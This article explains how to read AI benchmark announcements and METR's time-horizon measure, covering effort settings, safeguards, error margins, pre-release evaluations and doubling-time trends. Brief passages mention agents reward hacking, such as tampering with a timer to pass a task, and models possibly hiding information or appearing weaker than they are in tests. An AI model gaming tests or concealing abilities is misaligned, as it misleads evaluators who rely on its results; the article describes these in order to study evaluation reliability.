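The same two models can look almost equal or far apart depending on the test. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026; its publicly available predecessor was Opus 4.8. The first three rows below come from a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from company documents. The last row comes from *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) by Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to produce data for AI developers. Mercor ran its own coding benchmark on Fable 5 before the launch.

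| Benchmark | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Gain in points | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.7% | 84.3% | 1.6 | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88.6% | 95.0% | 6.4 | 56% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 69.2% | 80.0% | 10.8 | 35% |
| APEX-SWE | 45.3% | 65.5% | 20.2 | 37% |

A company could honestly report a gain of under 2 points or one of 20. The order also changes with the arithmetic. SWE-bench Verified has the second-smallest gain in points but by far the largest reduction in failures, because Opus 4.8 had so few failures left. (The faults in Verified make its last few points hard to interpret anyway.)

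Franzen counts 15 lines of scores in Anthropic's November table, with one of the two new Claude models leading on 13. Anthropic did report a loss to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on business automation. But Anthropic chose what to include in the table, and its model might lead on fewer lines if someone else chose them. The table also has no score for Carbon on several lines, which makes it harder to see where Carbon might have won.

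### Rivals' scores

A company can test its rivals' models itself or copy the scores they published. Anthropic copied the published scores for Fable 5, according to the marketing firm Digital Applied (2026), which went through the system card. Copying avoids the risk of testing a rival's model carelessly, but the models may then have been tested under different conditions.

Two scores may not be comparable even when the benchmarks share a name. In Anthropic's table, GPT-6 Astra scores 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the same model 69% on its own version of that benchmark. The two versions must differ in their tasks, scoring or settings, so ranking one company's model by the first and another's by the second would be meaningless.

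How large a lead looks also depends on the choice of rivals. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 (Zeeb, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained*), more than two months before Anthropic compared it with Fable 5.2. Carbon was newer, but Google had so far released it only to a limited group.

### Computing effort, scaffolds and machines

According to Franzen's figures from the system card, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per FrontierCode task at High effort and $44.70 at Max. Opus 5.5 at Max cost $12.82 per task and scored nearly the same as Fable 5.2 at High. If Fable 5.2's score at High is the 45.5% in Anthropic's table, going from High to Xhigh raised it by about 3.5 points. Spending more doesn't always help, since Fable 5.2 at Max cost more than six times as much as at High but scored lower than at Xhigh.

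At High effort, Fable 5.2 no longer scores higher than Opus 5.5, but it does the work for about half the price. Progress between the two models could therefore appear on a chart as a higher score or a lower cost, depending on the effort setting. These figures also make it hard to judge Carbon's score, which came from a run at Medium effort.

The effect of scaffolds is less clear. In April 2026 a forum post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argued that METR had underestimated the best coding agents since May 2025 because it did not test models in Claude Code and Codex, the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to programmers. The post was later corrected to acknowledge that METR had tried Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and found no significant difference. This is evidence against a very large effect, but METR's error margins are too wide to rule out a moderate one. On Terminal-Bench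 2.1, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's own scaffold, 0.9 points below Fable 5. A small advantage from the scaffold could produce or reverse a gap of that size.

An agent's score can also depend on how much memory and time it gets. It may need a lot of memory to build a large program, or hours to run the program's tests. If it runs out of either, it fails even if its approach was right. Anthropic's product page lists no memory or time limits for its two coding benchmarks, so a reader can't tell whether all the models had the same resources.

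### Attempts and error margins

Digital Applied reports that Anthropic averaged most of Fable 5's scores over five trials. This makes the scores steadier but doesn't remove chance differences due to which tasks are in the benchmark. Mercor published error margins of about 6 points either way. Fable 5's 20-point lead on APEX-SWE is too large to be chance, while the three models ranked just below Opus 4.8, at 41.5%, 41.3% and 40.8%, are effectively tied. Anthropic's November table has no error margins. If FrontierCode's margins are similar to Mercor's, the 3.6-point gap between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is weak evidence by itself, although the matching result on FrontierSWE strengthens it.

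A government test shows why the number of attempts matters. The UK AISI built a simulated computer network that takes 32 steps to break into. According to the article *How good is Mythos?*, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, and did so in at least one of ten attempts, so its success rate could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. The test also measures hacking, which overlaps with programming but is poor evidence of how well a model builds and maintains software.

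### The model tested and the model sold

Fable 5 differs from Mythos 5 only in its safeguards, which hand some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, this happened in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, and it scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5. If Fable 5 did as well as Mythos 5 in the trials without a handover, it must have passed only about 70% of the trials with one. That is well below the 82.7% that Opus 4.8 scored on the whole benchmark. Either the tasks that triggered the safeguards were harder than average, or switching models partway through a task lowered the score.

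The difference varies a lot between benchmarks, and was only 0.3 points on SWE-bench Pro. Anthropic reported Fable 5.2's coding scores with the safeguards on, which makes them the right scores for predicting what customers will get. A forecaster who wants to know what AI can do inside Anthropic should use Mythos scores where they exist.

Early charts can also contain mistakes. Two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic corrected several figures in its *System Card* (2026) that had the name Mythos instead of Fable. It also corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 did best on one benchmark, from Max to High.

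### METR's tests before release

METR examined Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 before Anthropic released them. Its summaries are the closest thing to an outside check at launch, though each relied partly on information from Anthropic.

In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's ability. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. It also misread subtle instructions at times, and on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. METR could not establish an upper bound because it did not have enough hard tasks ready.

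METR judged the results consistent with a model roughly on trend, but without an upper bound, they might also have been consistent with a model well above trend. METR said a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic supported the on-trend reading. It concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research and development on frontier projects lasting several weeks. It said it would need more time, tests and information to be more confident.

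When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on what it already knew about earlier models. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made an employee available for an interview. METR also had access to the model for ten business days and ran a few of its own tests. One was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In another, the model had to carry out open-ended research and write it up.

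Anthropic then wrote that the 5.1 models' effect on the speed of its research was in line with current trends, and that the findings from METR's external testing were consistent with this. METR had based its view largely on Anthropic's own data, so its agreement adds less support than an independent finding would.

The summary for Mythos 5.2 came out on release day, but METR (2026) made its observations by September 23, using an early version of the model. METR considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. Its main reasons were the model's strong performance in the model-training contest and information from Anthropic. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but said it was uncertain. METR refers readers to its later assessment of research at Anthropic, for which it saw much more internal information.

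METR wrote the first drafts of the 5.1 and 5.2 summaries, and Anthropic could review and edit them before METR approved the final text. METR states this at the top of both summaries and describes the agreements as unpaid. The same terms applied to Opus 5.5, and METR (2026) also says it did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with its own risk thresholds for that model. Readers can't see what changed between the drafts and the final versions.

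Some facts about a model are also very hard for an outside tester to check. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied on OpenAI's assurances that training had not encouraged the model to hide relevant information and that nobody had artificially suppressed its abilities. If such an assurance were false, a model could look weaker in the tests than it was.

### From one announcement to a trend

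An announcement can show that a company had a model by a certain date that reached a certain score under certain settings, and that the model beat older ones on the same version of the same test. Both points are fairly secure for Fable 5.2, because the model improved on both coding benchmarks and METR saw a clear improvement over Fable 5.1 on METR's own task.

The pace of improvement is much harder to get from an announcement. Anthropic's FrontierCode score rose 16.7 points in 69 days, or about seven points a month, counting from Fable 5.1 (METR summary dated September 1). Counting from Opus 5.5 (summary dated September 22), it rose 3.6 points in 48 days, or about two points a month. A longer baseline would help, but R&D World's June table and Anthropic's November table share no coding benchmark. Even the dates are doubtful over so short a period, since METR finished observing an early Mythos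 5.2 one day after it published its summary of Opus 5.5.

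## How is the length of task an AI can complete measured?

Forecasters who want a trend over several years need a measure that works for both old and new models. Release announcements rarely provide one, because companies drop benchmarks once they become too easy for new models. METR's time horizon is meant to solve this by rating every model on the same scale, the time tasks take humans. GPT-2, released in 2019, has a 50% time horizon of about two seconds, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has one of about 12 hours.

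Both figures depend on choices about tasks, people and statistics. These choices hardly affect a comparison between GPT-2 and Opus 4.6, but they matter a great deal in determining whether Opus 4.6's horizon is six hours or 20.

### Choosing tasks and timing people

METR introduced its set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.0, in March 2025 and replaced it with Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026. According to Alexander Barry's analysis for METR (2026), 66 of the 228 tasks in version 1.1 are very short software tasks, some of which take a person about a second. Another 157 come from HCAST, a larger collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. The other five come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems in which the agent has to make something work as well as possible. None of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours.

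METR wants each task to be a single piece of work that people couldn't easily divide among themselves, so solving 1,000 one-hour math problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complex system, where fixing one problem reveals another that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

To find out how long a task takes, METR pays people to do it as quickly as they can. They are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents.

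METR combines the times from successful attempts at a task by taking their geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. One very slow person affects the geometric mean less than the ordinary average. In a list of the measure's limitations for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa, a main author of the paper that introduced time horizons, estimated that ordinary averages would make the human times about 25% longer.

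Failed attempts don't count toward a task's length, so if a third person gave up on the same task after six hours, its official length would still be two hours. Kwa says that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, but he accepts that counting failures would make the official lengths longer. For tasks that nobody attempted or finished, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone needed while checking that the task worked.

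### Running the agent

METR runs the agent six times on each task, although Barry gives eight as the typical number. Each run counts as a pass or a fail.

Agents sometimes pass a task without actually doing it, which researchers call reward hacking. If the task is to make a program faster, for example, an agent might tamper with the timer. METR looks for such cases in the run records using AI models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the scores. METR also checks whether the agent had enough tokens, because an agent that ran out might have finished with more.

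### Fitting the curve

The next step is to estimate how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR uses a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that is common in statistics for yes-or-no outcomes:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

- p is the predicted chance that the agent completes a task.
- t is the time the task takes a person.
- h is the agent's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel out and p is one half.
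- β is the slope, which controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

For each agent, METR uses the known t of each task to find the values of h and β that make the results of the agent's runs most probable. It gives similar tasks less weight, so that a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

Each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure (the chance of failure divided by the chance of success) by e^β. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6 for METR's original tasks, so each doubling multiplies these odds by about 1.8. METR considered the link between the time a task takes humans and a model's success too weak to give a meaningful horizon if more than half of the models had a β below 0.25.

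The same curve gives the 80% horizon. When p is 0.8, the odds of success are 0.8/0.2, or 4. The formula then requires β(log₂ h − log₂ t) to equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is about 1.386. Solving for t gives:

80% horizon = h × 2^(−1.386/β)

As an illustration, suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6. The exponent is −2.31, and the 80% horizon is about 2.4 hours, a fifth of the 50% horizon. The rest of this imaginary agent's curve is as follows:

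| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 92% |
| 1.5 hours | 86% |
| 3 hours | 77% |
| 6 hours | 65% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 35% |
| 48 hours | 23% |

There is no sharp boundary at the horizon. This agent would fail about one in 12 tasks of 45 minutes and complete almost a quarter of those that take 48 hours. (Barry writes the formula with natural logarithms, which changes the scale of β. The slope of 0.6 here would be about 0.87 in his version.)

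METR estimates the uncertainty by drawing random samples of its task families, tasks and runs, and refitting the curve to each one. The confidence interval spans the middle 95% of the results. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's first estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

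### What a time horizon doesn't mean

When an agent has a two-hour horizon, the two hours are a person's working time. The most common mistake is to think that the agent works on its own for that long. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up. Running all night on a task that takes a person ten minutes would not lengthen an agent's horizon.

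The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of similar length, so an agent's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. When METR tested GPT-5, it estimated the model's horizon at the time to be about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed every run on about a third, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who tried GPT-5 repeatedly on one job of that length would therefore often see the same outcome each time.

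An employer also can't safely give an AI every job shorter than its horizon. Kwa says some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failures are costly or hard to spot. The formula gives the imaginary agent above a 99% horizon of less than four minutes, but METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because its data can't support them. Kwa estimates that measuring them would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could reach 99%, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

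A horizon also applies only to the kind of work it was measured on. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. Kwa estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Finally, METR thinks its human times are probably longer than an expert would need in an ordinary job, because they are for newcomers to a project. If an experienced employee needs an hour for a repair that takes a newcomer four, METR's method would count it as a four-hour task. A company that compared an AI's four-hour horizon with its own employees' four-hour jobs would overestimate the AI.

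### The shortage of long tasks

Version 1.1 added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*. METR mostly removed or changed tasks because they had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or openings for reward hacking. It also doubled the number of long tasks, although it had measured human times for very few of them:

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
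| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Horizon of GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Horizon of GPT-5 | 2 hours 18 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The models were the same in both versions, yet GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and this GPT-4 model's fell by 57%. METR had also moved to new software for running the agents, but it attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance. The new horizons were generally within the old confidence intervals, which were wide. The update made recent growth look faster because the older models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose.

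Adding more long tasks let METR estimate the strongest models' horizons more precisely. For Opus 4.5, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But for 26 of the 31 long tasks, someone estimated the length without timing a successful attempt. Long tasks matter most for estimating the best models' horizons, since those models pass most of the shorter ones.

On May 8, 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, including many that the agent usually fails. The suite stops at 30 hours, so it has few tasks longer than a 16-hour horizon. Adding runs doesn't help, because they would repeat the same few tasks. METR has been building longer tasks, but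 in November Kinniment and colleagues still described the abilities of new models as getting harder to measure.

### How the estimate for Opus 4.6 changed

METR published its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, about 14 hours 30 minutes, on February 20, 2026. On March 3, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes.

The mistake was a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve a little too shallow. (Statisticians call such a penalty regularization and often use it to keep a fit from following random variation too closely.) A shallower curve lengthens a strong model's horizon because most of the tasks the model has attempted are shorter than that horizon. Suppose an agent completes 80% of 2.4-hour tasks. Its curve reaches 50% at 12 hours if the slope β is 0.6, but at more than 16 hours if β is 0.5. For the weakest models, the mistake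 tended to shorten the horizon instead.

Under the corrected method, a model's 50% horizon can still fall when its results improve, as Barry showed with Opus 4.6. The model occasionally fails very short tasks. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on such tasks, so even a few failures make the fitted curve shallower. When Barry changed the data to give Opus 4.6 a perfect record on tasks under 15 minutes, the fitted curve became steeper, staying high for longer and then falling faster. The model's 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

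Barry also fitted the results with other reasonable curves, which reduced the estimated 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. Estimating a separate slope for each model, as METR does, may therefore add more noise than information.

The choice of tasks can matter even more. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five RE-Bench problems, and Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when Barry used only the private tasks. Excluding RE-Bench caused almost all of the drop. Opus 4.6 had passed every run of one RE-Bench problem that Opus 4.5 always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. Opus 4.6 also did well on similar problems elsewhere, so Barry suspects that the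 drop just reflects how much a handful of tasks can affect a horizon.

| How the estimate was made | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| First published | About 14.5 hours |
| After the correction | 12 hours |
| Corrected, with a perfect record on tasks under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Corrected, adjusted for errors in the human times | 7.6 hours |
| Corrected, private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5.3 hours |

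All of these lie within the confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours that Cotra (2026) reports for the model in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally either. She finds it more informative that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks of over eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. That result was enough for her to raise her forecasts for 2026. It depends on the estimated lengths of those tasks, but not on the shape of a curve.

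The 80% horizons are less reliable than the 50% ones, and Kwa describes the 80% horizon as something of an afterthought. The fitted curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately, and better results on hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes after the correction, compared with 2.4 hours for the imaginary agent with the same 50% horizon. The difference comes entirely from Opus 4.6's shallower slope, with a β of about 0.41 calculated from its two horizons.

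Critics disagree about whether METR's 80% horizons are too short or too long. Barry's alternative curves raised those of recent models by up to 100%. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AI, so an agent that does well on a task of typical difficulty may do much worse on one chosen at random. A commenter on Moss's post objects that METR's simple curve should already reflect this variation, because the harder tasks lower the success rates to which METR fits the curve. This is a good objection, though a logistic curve can only approximate the effect.

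### Errors in the human times

METR's confidence intervals account for chance in the choice of tasks but not for uncertainty in how long each task takes a human, which is considerable. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the times METR's researchers estimated are within a factor of four. A task with an estimated length of 16 hours could plausibly take four hours or 64.

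Random errors like these tend to inflate the horizons. The tasks with the longest listed times are disproportionately ones whose times are too high, so a model that solves them gets too much credit. Barry tried to correct for this by adding extra random errors to the times, measuring how much the horizons rose, and extrapolating backward to times with no error. The correction shortened Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, but he considers this very uncertain and can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60% for the leading models. When he instead capped every task at eight hours, the horizons of recent models fell by only 10–15%.

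ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, posted on November 29, 2026, accounted for three things that METR's method ignores: failed attempts, the small number of attempts at many tasks, and the rough estimates for tasks that nobody had completed. Including this uncertainty made the confidence intervals for the horizons 14% wider, a small change given how wide they already were.

Counting the failed attempts made the horizons 28–47% longer, since a task that some people failed is probably harder than it looks from the successful times alone. Barry's correction makes the horizons shorter. Nobody has yet combined the two corrections, so it isn't clear whether METR's published horizons are too long or too short overall.

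ErnestScribbler's largest shift, the factor of 2.3 in either direction, came from a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people. METR would make such an error if, for example, the people it hired were all unusually fast or all unusually slow. Opus 4.6's horizon could then be anywhere from about five to 28 hours.

Such an error barely changes the doubling time because it affects all models equally. If every human time is 2.3 times too long, every model's horizon is too, and the ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same.

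An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, recent models' horizons would be too short compared with those of older models, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows. Errors in the estimated times could bias the doubling time either way. Kwa passes on a colleague's warning that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, because most of its longer tasks have no measured times.

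### Are longer tasks harder for AI?

The time a task takes humans, even if measured perfectly, could be a poor guide to how difficult the task is for an AI. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using results from 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks.

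Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of tasks and the ability of models with item response theory, a method that testing companies use for exams. It estimates the difficulty of each question from which students get it right, and the ability of each student from which questions they get right. Nguyen and Fithian then examined how difficulty changed with the time humans take to complete a task. They used a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, so the relationship didn't have to be a straight line.

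The relationship between how long a task takes a person and how difficult it is for an AI was close to a straight line for most lengths, but almost flat between two and 30 minutes. A 25-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a three-minute one. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

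Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves by dividing the tasks into five groups, keeping similar tasks together, and predicting the results in each group from the other four. Both versions of their method beat a standard logistic curve on all 12 measures of accuracy, though the margins were uncertain for most individual models. Much of the improvement came from six models with horizons between two and 15 minutes. Some of the method's horizon estimates for those six were outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

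The old and new curves were nearly identical for the strongest models, so the finding barely affects current horizons. It does change what the chart shows about the period around GPT-4, when a relatively small gain in ability could move a model from a four-minute to a 15-minute horizon.

The study also found that a model got the same result on every run of a task 83% of the time. That share would be about 60% if each run were an independent trial with the chance of success that the standard curve predicts. Most of what METR learns therefore comes from the number of different tasks, and running an agent more times on the few long ones adds little.

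Nguyen and Fithian also took their estimates of each model's ability, which don't use hours directly, and rescaled them to fit METR's chart. The match was almost perfect (R² = 0.996) and visibly closer than the match between METR's time horizons and their own. METR's figures therefore seem to be a good measure of ability on these tasks. The conversion from ability to hours is doubtful, though, and a forecast of when AI will manage a month-long project depends on it.

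The analysis assumes that METR's tasks are representative of real work and that the human times are accurate. Outside METR's suite, human time can be a much poorer guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding of a weak link between the two for questions about videos, and a similar finding by Mertens and colleagues in 2026 across a broad range of paid work. The link can be weak in programming too. Kwa notes that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs. Price should be a decent guide to how long a job takes, and he doesn't know why the correlation is missing.

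### Tasks that take weeks or months

Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising in a straight line beyond METR's longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the line could flatten again or steepen. If it flattens, a small improvement in ability would lengthen the horizon from days to months, whereas the horizon would hardly move on a steep stretch even if models were improving quickly.

Cotra gives a reason to expect a flat stretch. A one-hour debugging job is hard to share because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A month-long software project is much easier to split up, and a project of several person-years almost always consists of smaller pieces that different people can do at the same time. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers and divide a large project among the others. In the extreme case, they could then make steady progress on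 a project of any size, and a horizon of a year would require little more ability than a horizon of two weeks.

She thinks this probably won't work completely. People on a large project benefit from understanding the whole project in ways that written plans don't capture, and dividing a six-month project into pieces that don't need that understanding might take two months alone. But agents are cheap and can do far more planning and record-keeping than a human team would tolerate, so she expects it might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

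One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring very long tasks by the calendar time that a large team would need. A project that takes one person a year but a team only two weeks would count as a two-week task. This scale would no longer reward an AI for doing many small jobs in a row. But METR would have to pay whole teams to get the human times, and so far it has measured times for only five of its 31 longest tasks.

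## How fast is the length of task growing, and is the growth exponential?

In March 2025, METR estimated that time horizons double about every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. In November 2026, it put the doubling time at 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year. The two estimates cover different models and tasks, so only part of the difference reflects faster progress.

### Successive estimates

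METR gets a doubling time by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's 50% horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. The seven-month doubling time covers models from 2019 to early 2025. METR already thought at that point that the horizon might have been doubling every four months in 2024, but only six data points supported the faster figure, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the trend.

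The January 2026 update put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) refitted METR's public data in October and got almost the same figure in *The Customer Is the Builder*, a study of whether companies will write their own software instead of buying it. They left out models with horizons above 16 hours, the longest METR can measure reliably. Kinniment and colleagues' November estimate uses an enlarged set of tasks.

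| Published | Basis | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Models from 2019 on, version 1.0 tasks | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | Models from 2023 on, version 1.1 tasks | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| October 2026 | The same series, refitted by Malo and colleagues | 129 days (102–154) | 7.1-fold |
| November 2026 | Enlarged set with longer tasks | 3.6 months (2.1–4.9), or about 110 days | 10-fold |

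The November interval runs from about 5-fold to 52-fold growth a year. The January estimate, a doubling time of 4.3 months, is well inside it. The November figure is therefore weak evidence that growth sped up during 2026, though it is hard to reconcile with a return to doubling every seven months.

### METR's update of November 2026

The enlarged set includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. Few of these longer tasks have formal human baselines, so the new trend depends heavily on such estimates.

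METR's fitted line reaches a task length of 200 hours, or five 40-hour weeks, in July 2027. At 3.6 months per doubling, the line is at roughly 44 hours in late November 2026. Any single model may be above or below it.

The new line is lower than an extrapolation from the old series. The highest horizon in the old series is 17.4 hours, for a model released in April 2026. If that doubled every 129 days, it would reach about 60 hours by late November, when the new line is at 44 hours. The gap may exist because the April model was ahead of the trend, or because the new tasks are harder for AI than their lengths suggest. The April model's horizon was also beyond the range that METR can measure reliably.

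The update also included open-ended tasks that call for judgment, and on these the models did worse than experts. The models had to design evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and score philosophical arguments, which they did less well than humans. Newsroom America, summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar."

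A grade like "borderline above the bar" can't be turned into a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. The 3.6-month doubling time therefore applies to work that a program can check. OpenAI reported a similar gap that week, with its models doing worse on tasks its employees assigned than on METR's original tasks.

### New tasks or faster progress?

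METR's January update offers a way to separate real acceleration from the effect of changing the tasks, because METR calculated doubling times for several periods on both sets:

| Models released | Version 1.0 tasks | Version 1.1 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onward | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days |

In the first column the tasks stay the same, and the doubling time still falls from 196 days to 109. In the bottom row the models are mostly the same, and changing the tasks shortens the doubling time from 109 days to 89. Most of the speed-up was therefore already present on the old tasks. (The two figures for 2019 onward match partly because METR never ran GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and reused their old horizons.)

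The statistical support for faster growth is weaker than it appears in the table. On the old tasks, the 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 129 to 211 days, which includes the long-run figure of 196. METR gave no intervals for the estimates since 2024, which are based on fewer models.

ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, saw the same pattern while only the old tasks existed. He put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. He had thought that a big expansion of training might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 came in at a little over two hours, so progress was faster than before but without the jump he had considered possible.

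Part of the acceleration could also come from the easy stretch of the scale that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes. In version 1.1, the horizon rose from about five minutes for GPT-4o (May 2024) to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). That is a doubling every 2.6 months, and most of the growth was on the easy stretch.

Growth slowed after that but stayed faster than the old rate. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes between them. That is 2.4 doublings, or one about every 3.7 months, and none of that growth was on the easy stretch. A calculation from two models is rough, since each horizon could be off by a factor of two, but it's still good evidence that horizons have been growing faster than they did before 2024.

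Growth rates measured over very short periods are much less reliable. After Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, the blog *AGI Progress Journal* calculated a doubling time of 45.5 days for the previous six months. At that pace, horizons would have grown from the 14.5 hours METR then estimated for Opus 4.6 to 200 hours by about the end of July, but METR's line was still at 44 hours in late November.

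### Earlier trends against later models

To test whether the trend can make predictions, Malo and colleagues fitted it only to leading models released before February 2025, when coding agents became available, and compared its predictions with the performance of later models. They note that even a good result could not show that the trend will continue.

A rough version of this test takes only a little arithmetic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 60-minute horizon in February 2025, and Opus 4.6 appeared about 11 months later:

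| Assumption | Predicted horizon for February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 3.1 hours |
| Doubling every 4 months | 7.2 hours |
| METR's measurement of Opus 4.6 | 12 hours (5.3–66) |

The long-run growth rate was much too slow. The faster rate that METR tentatively noticed in 2024 gives a prediction within the error margin, but still below the central estimate.

Forecasters who adjusted for this also tended to guess low. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours for the best model at the end of the year, up from the "somewhat less than 20 hours" that the 2019–2025 trend implied. Her 80th percentile was about 40 hours. METR's line is already above that, though it is now based on different tasks.

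*WeirdML Time Horizons* checks the growth rate on a different set of tasks, the unusual machine-learning problems in the WeirdML benchmark. The benchmark's creator couldn't afford to pay people to do the tasks, so language models predicted how long a typical AI researcher would take to reach various scores. Across ten successive leading models, the time horizon doubled every 4.8 months, with a 95% interval of 3.8 to 5.8.

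WeirdML's horizons are much longer than METR's. GPT-5's is 14.5 hours, about four times METR's figure, and Opus 4.6's is about 38 hours, three times METR's. The language models may have overestimated how long people need, or WeirdML's tasks may suit AI better, but neither would affect the doubling time if it lengthens every horizon by the same factor.

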